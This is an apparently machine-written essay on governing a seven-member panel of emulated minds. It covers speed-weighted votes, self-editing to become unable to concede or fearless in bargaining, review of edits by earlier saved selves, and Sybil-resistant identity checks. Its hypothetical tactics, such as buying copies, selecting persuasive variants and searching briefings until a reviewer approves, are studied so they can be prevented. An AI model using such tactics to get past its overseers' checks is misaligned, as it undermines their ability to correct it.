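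A stricter rule would suspend all seven members between meetings and ban private helpers. For the members, each meeting would begin the moment the previous one ended, so they couldn't lobby, prepare or sleep on a decision. After five three-hour meetings they would have been awake for 15 hours, so the schedule would have to include time for sleep. A member who ran only during a three-hour weekly meeting would experience about six and a half days a year, or one hour for every 56 her family lived.

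Suspension would also give more power to outsiders. Someone would still have to write the papers for the next meeting, and the members could not watch them do it. The seven would be equal to one another, but they would all depend on the host's staff or whoever else prepared the agenda.

A less drastic option is for the charter to replace private helpers with a shared research staff, give each member the same number of hours of its work, and send every request and result to all seven members. But Ben could then no longer investigate a doubt about his own position without his colleagues finding out. If the staff are emulations, copies of a single person would bring the same blind spots to every report, and copies of Ada might keep working for her. The panel could avoid both problems by drawing staff from several lineages that have no seat.

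In a three-hour meeting, equal speaking time gives each member about 25 minutes. If emulated people behave like the human groups in the leadership experiments, that cap would limit the influence they gain just by talking. Members should not be able to give away unused minutes, because Ada would collect them from her allies. A random speaking order for each topic would stop her from always going first or last.

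Written rounds remove the speaking order. Each member writes a statement and sends the chair a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the statement, but it will no longer match if the author later changes a word. Once the chair has all seven codes, the members release their statements at the same time and start writing replies. The other members therefore have to form their opinions before reading Ada's, which preserves some of the independence that makes a majority worth consulting.

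Ada's statement may still be better prepared than the others. With a 2,000-word limit, her colleagues can read everyone's statements in about an hour, but hers might condense 100 days of work. Written rounds would therefore work best with a time budget and a shared staff. Suspending members between meetings is simpler to check, because any instance running then breaks the rule, but ease of checking seems a poor reason to give seven people almost no life outside a committee.

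### Letting speeds differ and adjusting the votes

Alternatively, the panel could let its members run at different speeds and change how much their votes count. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation "works badly" but that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring.

His assumptions about cost suggest one reason why equal votes would fail. An instance at one-thousandth of human speed costs about *c*/1,000 per hour, so Ada could run a thousand of them for the price of one ordinary instance. During a ten-minute vote, each would experience 0.6 seconds, barely enough time to answer. If votes are proportional to speed, those thousand copies share one vote, and Ada gets the same votes for her money whether she buys copies or speed.

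Weighted voting is common in some settings. *Plurality*, an online book about technology and democracy, cites companies, where each share carries a vote, and federal bodies that take account of population. In the 2013 thread *Ideas wanted*, one contributor asked whether someone running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year government term would last 40 years for them. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) similarly object that one person, one vote does not give proportional weight to people with stronger interests in the outcome.

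This argument suits an electorate better than a panel. Panel members are supposed to decide on behalf of other people, so their personal stakes should carry little weight. Ada could also increase her stake whenever she liked by running faster.

If Ada runs at ten times human speed and her six colleagues run at human speed, she has ten of the 16 votes. A motion needs nine, so she can pass one even if everyone else opposes her. A speed factor of 7 would be enough, just as seven instances were enough under the careless charter that gave every instance a vote. With a two-thirds threshold, a motion would need 11 votes, so at a factor of ten she would need one ally to pass it but could still block any motion alone.

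Another contributor to the 2013 thread objected that if emulations can convert money into speed, the scheme approximately means "more power to rich people". Someone replied that this would make little difference unless speed were the cheapest way to buy political influence, which it probably wouldn't be. On a panel with seven fixed seats, it would be hard to find anything cheaper, though the reply may be right for a large state with campaigns to fund and newspapers to buy. If only speed at the time of the vote counts, nine extra votes for ten minutes cost Ada 1.5*c*. She could still buy them if speed were averaged over the previous year, but the price would rise to 78,840*c*.

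Her colleagues could run faster too. They would need ten votes between them, or an average speed factor of about 1.67, to stop Ada from having a majority by herself. As with copies, everyone would then pay more just to keep their share. A further comment in *Ideas wanted* raised the possibility that competing for voting power could become as taxing as open conflict.

The role of money might not trouble Hanson, since he lists the sale of votes and citizenship among the practices an emulation society might adopt. But a podcaster who interviewed him in 2016 complained that in the book "citizenship and voting are both for sale".

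Quadratic voting could reduce the effect. Posner and Weyl propose this system, in which people buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number they buy. If speed took the place of money, a speed factor of 10 would give Ada about 3.2 votes (√10) out of 9.2, and she would have to run at more than 36 times human speed to win alone. The panel would need to apply the formula to each lineage's total speed, because ten copies at human speed would otherwise have ten votes.

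Under an equal-speed rule, Ada would conceal any extra speed. If votes were weighted by speed, she would advertise it and might fake it, for example by running a copy of herself that slept all week at ten times human speed, or a program that counted steps without simulating anyone. To catch her, inspectors would need to know what each instance was doing as well as how fast it ran. Hanson suggests that police could use short-lived copies to study private information and report only violations, which might make such inspections more tolerable. But a panel that could inspect its members this closely could also enforce equal speed, and would then not need a weighting that lets its richest member outvote everyone else.

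The panel might do better to adjust votes in the opposite direction. A member who wanted to run fast could give up her vote and act as an adviser until the question was settled. Her preparation would still influence the others, but they would at least know that she had an advantage.

### When human speed is too slow

Giving every panel member the same clock speed leaves open what that speed should be. Human speed may be fast enough if the panel governs ordinary people. But in the society Hanson describes, a typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed and the economy doubles every few weeks. If the panel ran at human speed and met weekly, a three-hour meeting would last 125 days for the emulations waiting for its decision, and the next meeting would be 19 years away.

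Similar worries arise about AI systems that aren't emulated people. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) considers how the US Congress could oversee a government that does much of its work through AI agents. He argues in the chapter *Rapid fire governance* that Congress must be able to act quickly, because AI will work so fast that a month's delay might be equivalent to years.

The panel could run all its members at the same faster speed, which would keep them equal. At 100 times human speed, a week of deliberation would take an hour and 41 minutes. In the earlier example of a laboratory accident, Ada's colleagues would have as long as she did to study it and could check her advice. Running the whole panel at that speed for an hour would cost 700*c*, compared with 7*c* at human speed.

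The panel would then have the same advantage over everyone outside it that Ada had over her colleagues. Suppose it debates for one ordinary day at 100 times human speed and its members talk for eight hours of each subjective day. At 150 words a minute, the transcript would be 7.2 million words long, and a full-time reader would need about two months to read it. If the panel asks the public for comments and allows ten days for replies, its members must either pause or wait almost three subjective years.

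*The Em Who Was Thursday* (2016), a blog post about Hanson's book, describes slow observers who would see a fast civilisation's empires rise and fall within a breath. It also describes a king who imports cats to get rid of mice, then dogs to get rid of the cats, then lions to get rid of the dogs. A fast panel could make similar mistakes for a different reason, because it could correct its first decision before anyone outside had seen the effects.

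The members would also grow apart from the people they govern. At 100 times human speed, they would live ten years in about five weeks. If Hanson is right about ageing minds, a panel that always ran at 1,000 times human speed would need seven replacements roughly every 16 weeks. The retired members could keep running. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes how emulations might live off their investments by running very slowly, at very low cost. But the appointing authority would have to keep finding new people it trusted.

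Much of this trouble comes from running fast all the time. A panel could normally run at human speed, speed up together for an emergency and then pause while the outside world caught up. The scheduler makes this technically easy, but someone has to decide when to speed up. If Ada could order a speed-up alone, she could cut her colleagues off from outside advice just when they needed it. Requiring five of the seven to agree, and limiting the extra subjective time they can use each year, would make that harder.

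Outsiders also need ways to respond before a fast decision becomes permanent. alicemaz, in *governance ideology*, admires a fictional government that uses technology to speed up its decisions but keeps adjusting them with input from representatives of the people affected. The panel could do something similar by deliberating quickly but delaying any decision that would be hard to reverse. An order to close a dangerous laboratory could take effect immediately, while a decision to reopen it could wait a month for objections.

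A slow panel could still have a quick way to stop things. Fisher wants Congress to be able to suspend payments for the computing that the executive's AI uses. Similarly, the panel could write a rule that suspends a laboratory's licence after any unexplained accident, then decide at its next meeting whether to restore it. Someone faster would have to detect the accident and apply the rule, which would give them some of the panel's power. A halt also works only if stopping is safe, which may not be true of a hospital or a power grid. And if the ban expires unless the panel renews it, Ada can defeat it just by prolonging the slow panel's discussion until then.

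## How editing one's own mind can win power, and who should approve it

Even if the panel gives each lineage one seat, runs all seven members at the same speed and limits their hours of preparation, Ada can still edit her own mind, which can change what she does with those hours.

### Altering a mind and searching for a better one

Altering the emulation directly requires knowing what each part does. Ada needs much less knowledge to run a search, in which she tests many slightly different copies of herself and keeps the best.

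Shulman describes a version of this search in which an operator teaches thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. The operator could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. The operator could use the same methods to select for loyalty by testing the copies' motives instead of their output.

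Most of the benefit of such a search comes early. If persuasiveness varies among Ada's copies along a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Testing 100 copies for an hour each costs 100*c*, less than running one member for a week. But no test measures persuasiveness perfectly. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual persuasiveness, the top scorer among 100 copies is on average only about 1.25 standard deviations more persuasive than Ada.

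The search also changes traits that nobody meant to select. Ada's instructions to the engineers don't mention honesty, but suppose candid variants do slightly worse on the test, with a correlation of −0.3 between candour and score. The winner will then be about 0.75 standard deviations less candid than Ada. If each round produces as much new variation as the first, the loss reaches 3 standard deviations after four rounds.

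An engineer who alters a mind directly can at least tell the panel what she changed and why, but after a search, even Ada may not know what makes the winning version better.

### Stamina and persuasion

Human committees settle some questions because people want to go home. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or attention. If Ada edits out her boredom and fatigue, she can discuss the wording of a clause for eleven hours without losing interest, and her colleagues may accept her version just to finish. Running at the same speed as Ada does not protect them, because they still experience all eleven hours. A fixed closing time and a ban on calling votes late in a long meeting would help more.

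The edit could also backfire. Boredom helps people notice when their work is getting nowhere, and a version of Ada who never feels it might use her whole time budget on minor details such as punctuation.

Persuasiveness suits a search because it is easy to test. Each variant argues for lifting the ban, and a listener reports how convincing it was. If the listeners are Ada's own helper copies, she mostly gets better at convincing herself. Bostrom and Shulman describe a more dangerous possibility, in which experimenters use exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that works on the whole clan. With a stolen saved state of Ben, Ada could select the version of herself that Ben finds hardest to refuse. Written statements would remove the effect of her voice and manner, but she could still select her arguments in the same way.

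### Becoming unable to concede

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up her freedom to retreat. If Ben knows that Ada cannot back down, he must either yield or get no deal. People try to commit themselves in this way by staking their reputation on a public promise, or by sending a negotiator who has no authority to compromise. These methods are unreliable because people can often find a way out. An emulated person could instead edit her mind to remove her ability to concede.

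Suppose Ada and Ben must agree on how to divide a budget of 100, and both get nothing if they fail. The table gives Ada's share first.

| | Ben can concede | Ben cannot concede |
|---|---|---|
| Ada can concede | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Ada cannot concede | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If Ada edits herself first and Ben learns of it in time, his best choice is to accept 20. If both edit themselves on the same night, they deadlock. Suppose neither can see what the other is doing and both reason the same way. In equilibrium, each edits with 60 percent probability, the rate at which editing and not editing both bring an average of 32. They deadlock 36 percent of the time, and both do much worse on average than the 50 they would get if neither could edit. Both therefore have a reason to support a ban on such edits before the bargaining starts.

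How much Ada gains depends on how much the others need her vote. Under majority rule, any four of her colleagues can pass a motion without her, so they can ignore her if she will not compromise. She gains more when the other six split three to three, and most under unanimity. Although extra copies add no voting power under unanimity, members have the strongest motive under that rule to edit themselves to be unwilling to compromise.

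Ada's colleagues could respond by committing themselves never to give in to her, but then everyone would hurry to commit first. The charter's drafters could act before any of them, with a rule that counts a member who has made herself unable to concede on a question as abstaining on it. The edit would then win her nothing. The panel would have to distinguish such a member from one with firm principles. Ben may be as unable to vote for torture as Ada is to concede, but he already was when the authority appointed him, and he did not acquire the trait to win a negotiation.

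Some commitments would protect the panel. Bostrom and Shulman count the ability to make lasting promises among the benefits of modifiable minds, and suggest that credible commitments could discourage the "hardball" tactics that leave everyone worse off. In the earlier example of agenda control, Ada got the ban lifted in three rounds of voting because four of her colleagues would have broken a promise to reject her last proposal. If two of them, Femi and Grace, had edited themselves to vote against any change until the deadline, they and the ban's two firm supporters would have had the four votes needed to keep it. All six of Ada's colleagues would have preferred that result. The edit could also have expired at the deadline, making it far less worrying than a permanent one.

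### Losing the fear of a breakdown

A member can also bargain harder without losing the ability to concede. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing one unit of something and get nothing if they disagree. Each values a share *x* at √*x*, like the cautious players in Imai's example. Nash's solution maximises the product of their values, √*x* × √(1 − *x*), so each gets half.

Ada now edits herself to be risk-neutral, which means that she values a share in proportion to its size. The product becomes *x* × √(1 − *x*). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

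1/*x* = 1/(2(1 − *x*)),

so *x* = 2/3. Ada gets two-thirds and Ben one-third.

The two sides of the equation show how much risk of a breakdown Ada and Ben would each accept for a slightly larger share. Before the edit, a cautious Ada with half the unit would accept about a 1 percent risk of losing everything to gain one more percentage point. After the edit she would accept about 2 percent, while Ben would still accept only about 1 percent. As her share grows, she has more to lose and Ben has less, until they are equally willing to take the risk when she has two-thirds.

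The result agrees with a theorem that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. If one bargainer is more averse to every risk than another, the less averse one gets a better deal against the same opponent. Peters (1992) remarks in *Risk properties* that a player who became more risk-averse might envy his earlier, less risk-averse self, and that this is almost generically true of bargaining solutions. An emulated panel member could have a stored copy of that earlier self.

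If all seven members have square-root utility and bargain together, each gets 1/7. If only Ada edits herself to be risk-neutral, she gets 1/4 and the others get 1/8 each. If the others then make the same edit, everyone gets 1/7 again, but the panel has no cautious members left. Such a panel seems poorly suited to deciding whether to release a dangerous technology.

The edit also changes which gambles Ada will accept. Suppose bargaining for two-thirds instead of half creates some chance *p* that the talks collapse. The attempt is worth making by her original values if *p* is below about 13 percent, because (1 − *p*) × √(2/3) must exceed √(1/2). The edited Ada would try it at any chance below 25 percent. If the chance is between 13 and 25 percent, she takes a risk that she would have refused before she ordered the edit.

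Economists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Rausser and Simon call the link between caution and weak bargaining "highly fragile". They prove that a bargainer can become tougher against every opponent while becoming more averse to every gamble except those that might end in a breakdown or something nearly as bad. Ada could therefore lose her fear of failed talks, become more careful about ordinary risks, and still pass a general test of prudence.

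Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, ask why attitudes to risk should affect the division of a fixed sum when the outcome involves no chance. One answer is that bargainers fear a breakdown because they do not know what their opponents will do, but Nash's model does not include the probability of a breakdown. Volij and Winter use a different theory of choice, in which people value money in proportion to the amount and show caution in how they weigh probabilities. Under that theory, Nash's solution gives two cautious bargainers the same division however cautious they are, so Ada's edit would win her nothing.

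In other settings she might do better by becoming more fearful. Osborne studied a bargaining model in which each side waits for the other to give in, and found that someone may want to seem more risk-averse than he is. Volij and Winter also cite work by Roth and Rothblum on agreements that are gambles, where an opponent's caution can hurt you. Lifting the ban would be such a gamble, since an accident could leave everyone worse off than if the panel had never agreed. A very cautious member would need more in return to accept it. The two-thirds figure is therefore a prediction for one kind of bargain under one theory, and Ada would need to know which kind she was in before choosing an edit.

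### Caring more about the result

A panel might want to consider how strongly its members feel, so that a majority with a mild preference does not always defeat a minority with an intense one. If it relied on members' own reports, Ada would exaggerate. Even if the panel could catch every lie, she could edit her mind to feel as strongly as she claimed.

Making all her preferences stronger might not help. Shulman and Bostrom explain that in standard utility theory, multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant does not change her choices. We can tell from her choices how much she wants one thing compared with another, but not whether she wants everything ten times as much as Ben does. Comparing how strongly they want things requires a further assumption, so several methods rescale people's preferences to give each person an equal say.

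Even when all members have equal say, Ada can gain power by editing herself to care about only one question. Suppose each member has 100 points to divide among ten questions in proportion to how much she cares, and Ada's six colleagues put 10 on each. Ada edits herself to care only about the ban and truthfully puts all 100 points on it. Her colleagues have only 60 points on the ban between them, so she wins even if they all oppose her. A stricter method, similar to quadratic voting, fixes the sum of the squares of each member's points instead of the sum of the points. Ada can then put only about 32 points on the ban and needs two allies to win, compared with three in an ordinary vote.

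Ada gives up her say on the other nine questions, as a human fanatic would. But human fanatics usually stay fanatical, whereas Ada could be single-minded for a week and then restore her wider interests before the next vote.

Shulman and Bostrom find gaps in methods that give everyone an equal say. A digital thermostat might get as much weight as a complex mind, though this hardly matters among seven emulated people. The methods also ignore the feelings by which we judge how strong our own desires are. If the panel counts feelings to correct for this, Ada can edit hers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal matters that much. Designers could give a digital mind pleasures as strong as the worst torments, and perhaps stronger. If lifting the ban would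 bring Ada that much joy, adding up everyone's benefit would favour her over six ordinary colleagues. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster", a term from Robert Nozick.

Finally, an equal say gives powerful people no more weight than weak ones, so the powerful may refuse to take part. Weighting people by their bargaining power would keep them involved, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right". It would also reward Ada again for becoming unable to concede. The panel could avoid most of these problems by asking how strongly a decision affects the people its members govern and ignoring how strongly the members themselves feel about it.

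### Telling an edit from learning

All these edits are unfair to Ada's colleagues, but the authority that appointed her has a different reason to object. It chose her because it knew the values of the human she was emulated from, who had shown them over decades. If a search has made Ada less candid, or an edit has removed her caution, the person on the panel may now be someone the authority never assessed.

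But people also change without editing themselves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online post, argues that an emulation made from a single scan would tend to drift away from the original person unless someone acted to prevent it. And if the members could never change their minds, they would have little reason to meet. So the panel needs a way to distinguish learning, which it should welcome, from edits it might forbid.

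Neither the route by which a change reaches a mind nor the size of the change is a good guide to whether it should count as self-editing. Learning comes through the senses, while an edit changes the software directly. But in Shulman's teaching experiments each copy only takes lessons, and the operator who keeps one copy in a million has still chosen the resulting mind as surely as an engineer could. An engineer who repairs a damaged file does alter the software directly, yet this restores the person the panel had before. Size is no better a test, because people have undergone religious conversions overnight and a patient editor could spread a change over years.

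It is more promising to ask who chose what the member would become. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) considers agents that learn their values from people or from their surroundings. Learning future values can conflict with following current ones, so such an agent has a motive to manipulate what it learns. Ada is in a similar position if she chooses which experts to hear according to the person she wants to become. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem, but the panel's members are scanned human beings, who already have the motive, and humans act on it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how early choices could shape the long-term future, notes that people can already change their preferences by changing their friends or what they read. If the panel treated this as editing, it would have to supervise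 its members' friendships and reading.

Emulation makes another test possible. Suppose Ada returns from a month of study convinced that laboratories can contain the technology. The panel could run a copy of her saved before that month and give it the same lessons with the key results reversed. If the copy also ends up convinced, the evidence did not produce the belief. The test requires deceiving a person for a month, so the panel should use it rarely, if at all. It also can't be used to check changes in stamina or taste, which don't depend on evidence.

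The panel can also ask whether a later argument could undo the change. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain that no new evidence could change his mind, and a political extremist who makes his loyalty to a party irrevocable to prove its depth. Ordinary learning can make people stubborn, but its effects are seldom so hard to undo.

The most useful tests for a belief seem to be whether it was formed in response to evidence and whether new evidence could still change it. The panel doesn't need a full theory of learning to reject a belief that fails either test. Neither test would catch edits that keep Ada from ever getting tired or stop her worrying about failed negotiations, so somebody has to decide whether to permit edits like those.

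### Forbidding, sharing or approving edits

A complete ban on self-editing is the simplest rule, and it would stop members from competing to become fearless or immovable. It would also stop them from treating depression or correcting an error in the emulation that was slowly changing someone's personality. An exception for repairs seems necessary, but Ada may sincerely regard her caution as a defect and count removing it as a repair. The charter could limit repairs to restoring traits that a member demonstrably had when the authority appointed her. That would rule out improvements, even ones most people would welcome, such as a better memory for evidence.

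Alternatively, the panel could allow any edit that is open to all seven members. This might work for stamina, but it would not solve the problem with bargaining. Two members who cannot concede would still deadlock, and if all seven became fearless, they would divide the budget exactly as they did when they were all cautious. Members also may not benefit equally from the same edit. Shulman notes that some improvements might depend on peculiarities of the person they were tested on, so an edit that sharpens Ada's judgement could do nothing for Ben, or harm him.

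Allowing everyone to make an edit can also lead to pressure that nobody can refuse. Forethought expects that people might face strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever views their community condemns. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to factions, with each side exaggerating its commitment in response to the other. If three members made themselves incapable of doubting the ban, the other three might demand that Ada prove her good faith in the same way.

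Requiring approval from colleagues would deal with edits that give one member an advantage. If four of the other six had to agree, they would probably refuse to let Ada make herself unable to concede. But they might gladly approve an edit that made her more agreeable, and they could make it a condition of giving her something she wanted. After several such bargains the panel might have no dissenters left, even though every edited member had signed a consent form. Members could also trade approvals, with Ben supporting Ada's edit if she supported his.

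The authority that appointed a panel member would be a more independent judge of her edits, and it knows what it was looking for when it chose her. But if it could grant or refuse every edit, it could gradually shape the panel to its liking. A safer arrangement might require consent from the member, her colleagues and someone outside the panel, and let none of them impose an edit on anyone.

### Review by an earlier self

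Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a person's earlier saved states could also act as reviewers, approving or vetoing later modifications after observing their effects. Forethought proposes a similar check on AI systems that enforce a constitution. Operators would reload the original system to see whether its successors have kept its goals.

Operators might store Ada's state on Monday, make the edit and run the edited Ada for a month without giving her a vote. They would then start Monday's Ada, show her the records and let her question her successor. If she objected, they would undo the edit. Monday's Ada knows Ada's values better than any colleague does, and she has no rival seat to protect.

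Ada wants the ban lifted. Her earlier self from Monday may be delighted to meet a successor who never tires, bargains without fear and cannot concede, because these changes serve the aims she already has. Although review by an earlier self protects Ada's values from her own mistakes, it can't replace approval by colleagues because it doesn't protect Ben from her.

Having a member's most recent state review each edit can also fail to protect her values. Suppose a reviewer approves any edit that leaves the member within 5 points of the reviewer's own values, and each edit moves her 4 points in the same direction. Ten edits can then all pass and leave her 40 points from where she started. If her state from the day of her appointment reviewed every edit instead, it would reject the second, which would put her 8 points away.

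But the original Ada gradually becomes a worse judge. After twenty years she knows nothing of the evidence and arguments that changed her successor's mind, and she may veto what she would have accepted had she lived through the same events. She may also defend a prejudice that her successor was right to give up. Somebody could brief her, but a short briefing leaves out most of what happened, and a long one changes her too. Whoever writes the briefing will also have a lot of influence over her verdict.

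If the edited Ada controls the saved state, she can search for a briefing that wins the original's approval, just as she searched for a persuasive version of herself. Suppose a randomly chosen briefing has only a 5 percent chance of winning approval. If she privately tries 100 different briefings, each on a separate copy, the chance that at least one works is more than 99 percent, and she can submit that one. To prevent this, the panel would need to deny her access to the saved state and accept the first official review as final.

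Some edits remove the wish to reverse them. Forethought gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a person may make such an edit without foreseeing its drawbacks and then be unwilling to undo it. If Ada had made such an edit, she might hide its effects from the reviewer. If she already had her vote back, she might vote to abolish the reviews.

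The charter can reduce this risk by making each edit lapse unless Ada's earlier state approves it, and by barring the edited Ada from voting until then, so that she gains nothing by delay. A month's trial may still be too short, since a new loyalty could seem harmless until a crisis tests it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. This is a good reason for a panel to forbid self-protecting edits outright instead of relying on a later veto.

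When a veto succeeds, replacing the edited Ada with Monday's Ada would erase a month of a person's life against her will. The charter could instead return the seat to Monday's Ada and let the edited Ada live on without it. The panel would then have a member who had missed a month of its work, and the edited Ada would have lost her seat on the judgement of someone whose values she no longer shares.

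## Proving which mind holds a seat

If a review goes against the edited Ada, the panel has to return the seat to Monday's Ada and keep the other one out. Both will give the same name and tell the same childhood stories. Before the panel counts a vote from Ada's seat, it needs evidence for three claims:

- **Descent:** the voting instance comes from the scan of the Ada whom the authority appointed.
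- **Sole use:** no other instance is using the seat.
- **Integrity:** nobody has altered her in a way the charter forbids.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A secret copy of Ada who takes turns with her at meetings has the right descent and may be unaltered, but the seat has two users. An edited Ada may be the seat's only user and still be someone the authority never assessed.

### What an exact copy knows

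A password proves very little about which mind holds a seat, because every copy of Ada made after she learned it knows it too. She could also have told it to Ben, so it does not even prove that the mind descends from her. Nor does it detect edits, because an engineer who removes Ada's caution leaves her memory of the password intact.

Private memories have the same weaknesses. Ada's sister might ask about a holiday they took as children, but all of Ada's instances remember it, and a good imitation of Ada might pass too.

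*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a memory test meant to be easy to pass once but hard to pass again, because someone retaking it would confuse the second attempt with the first. Results with human subjects were far too unreliable for practical use, and the test would work even less well on emulations. Ada could save her state before the test and send a fresh copy each time, so no copy would remember an earlier attempt.

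### Voting without checking identities

The panel could avoid the problem if it had a voting rule under which extra identities gained nothing. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every rule that meets three conditions: it treats all options alike, nobody gains by staying away, and nobody gains by casting additional votes, whether identical or different. The rules may use chance. All of them have the following form:

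1. With some fixed probability, which may be zero, choose an option at random and ignore the votes.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If at least one person voted and every vote prefers the same one of the two, choose it. If the votes disagree, toss a fair coin between them.

With only two options, the draw always produces both, so the votes can affect the result only if they are unanimous.

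Suppose there are two options, and Ada votes to lift the ban while her six colleagues vote to keep it. If an extra vote to keep the ban raised that side's chance of winning, somebody would cast a false one. If it lowered the chance, a real voter would stay at home. A rule that avoids both problems must therefore count six votes to keep the ban the same as one. If the rule also treats both options alike, it has to decide by coin toss, as it would with one vote on each side, so Ada has an even chance of getting the ban lifted without making any copies.

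If all seven voted by tossing coins, they would be unanimous in only 2 of 128 patterns. Adding options does not help. In the earlier example with four policies, the members disagree about every pair, so each policy would win a quarter of the time. Guarding only against identical extra votes does not help much either. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* proves that even then, no rule without chance can both treat all options alike and give nobody a reason to stay away. These results do not apply to a rule that requires unanimity to change the status quo, because it favours one option.

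The theorem assumes that extra votes are free, whereas copies need hardware. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each extra vote cost a fraction *d* of what the voter would gain by winning. If both options have some votes and one leads by *L*, their rule gives the leader a winning chance of

½ + *dL*,

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises a side's chance by at most *d*, so it is never worth more than it costs. They prove that no other rule meeting their conditions gives the leading option a better chance. Once *d* reaches one-half, the rule is the same as majority voting.

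Allies can weaken this protection by sharing the cost of an extra vote that benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer give a second, more cautious rule for that case. The table applies both rules to the panel.

| Split of the seven votes | Majority's chance if extra votes are free | If each costs 15% of the value of winning | Same cost, shared by allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 5–2 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
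| 6–1 | 50% | 100% | 84% |

Each copy would cost far less than 15 percent of what the result is worth to Ada. If running an instance at human speed costs *c* an hour, running one for a ten-minute vote costs *c*/6. Suppose lifting the ban is worth as much to Ada as running one instance for a year, or 8,760*c*. Then *d*, the cost of a vote divided by the result's value to her, is 1/52,560, and six colleagues who all oppose her win 50.01 percent of the time. If the charter made every new voter run for a full year first, a vote would cost 8,760*c*. Majority voting would then be safe against Ada acting alone, but only if she valued the result at no more than 17,520*c*.

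As the number of voters grows, close results become rarer, so the chance that Wagman and Conitzer's first rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. A panel of seven is too small to benefit from this effect.

The panel has to check identities, though perhaps not all of them. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer 2007) proposes checking only as many voters as it takes to make false names useless. In a majority vote, the checkers ask for proof from one more winning voter than the losing side has votes, discard the votes of anyone who cannot provide it, and count again. Suppose seven instances of Ada, under seven names, outvote her six colleagues. The checkers question all seven, only one can produce Ada's identity papers, and the count falls to one against six. They then check two of the six colleagues and stop when both pass. In this example the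 method skips only four of the thirteen voters, and it assumes that somebody has already issued identity papers that a copy cannot duplicate.

### Why somebody has to vouch for the members

Computer networks also need proof of identity, because many of them protect data by storing it on several supposedly independent machines. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted central authority, one stranger can always pose as several, except under conditions he considers unrealistic for a large network.

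Suppose the panel has no central authority to confirm identities, and tests newcomers by giving each a computing puzzle to solve within a time limit. Someone with ten times the hardware of the weakest honest newcomer can pass as ten people. If the panel tests newcomers one after another, she can pass as any number, because she can reuse the same hardware for each test. If the panel accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for, then three dishonest members, or one with enough hardware to pass the direct test three times, can admit as many false members as they like.

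Puzzles of this kind measure hardware, which is what Ada would use to pack the panel. But the panel has an advantage over an open network because it has only seven members, and the authority that appointed them can certify each one before any copies exist. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the most commonly proposed defence, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one certificate.

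Proof-of-personhood schemes try to supply that method for human beings. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that an issuer give each person one credential, check at enrolment that she has not had one before, and re-examine holders regularly in case somebody has stolen or sold theirs. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper, describes several ways to check:

- Humanode scans faces in three dimensions, and another scheme uses the pattern of the iris. An emulation has no face or iris except as an image, which anyone can copy.
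- Idena gives participants a Turing test, which people are supposed to pass and programs to fail. An emulated person ought to pass, but so would all her copies.
- BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on people vouching for those they know. Ada's old friends could sincerely vouch for ten Adas.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* favours pseudonym parties. People gather in an enclosed space, the organisers close the doors at a fixed time, and each person receives one anonymous digital token on the way out. Anyone can compare the number of tokens with the number of people. The tokens expire at the next gathering. Nobody has to give a name, because the method relies only on people having, "still (at present)", one body each. Counting machines would not reliably count emulated people, because one machine may run several of them.

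Each member has one body before the scan, so the authority can check her identity in person then and tie everything that happens afterwards to that check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which each human gets at most one root credential and every agent carries a visible link to the human it works for, so that others can tell when several agents belong to one person. For the panel, the root would be the scan, and each instance would carry a link back to it.

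Giving each instance its own identifier would not be enough to prove which mind holds a seat. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines an agent by a unique identifier, the cryptographic keys it controls, its abilities, its degree of autonomy and a reference to its underlying model. Two agents could have different identifiers and the same model, just as two instances of Ada could appear under different names.

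### A registry of forks and a key outside the mind

The record of links could be a registry that all seven members can read. It starts with seven entries, one for each scan. Whenever a member forks, the registry records the time, a code identifying the mind's state at that moment, and the name of the instance that keeps the seat. To check Ada's descent, Ben follows the entries back to her scan. A copy of Ada who claims to be Carla would need entries that lead back to Carla's scan.

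Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying history, and honest members would have good reasons to keep the registry up to date. But a thief who starts a stolen copy of Ben will not register it, so the panel cannot rely on the registry to show that no other copies exist. It has to make sure that unregistered copies cannot vote.

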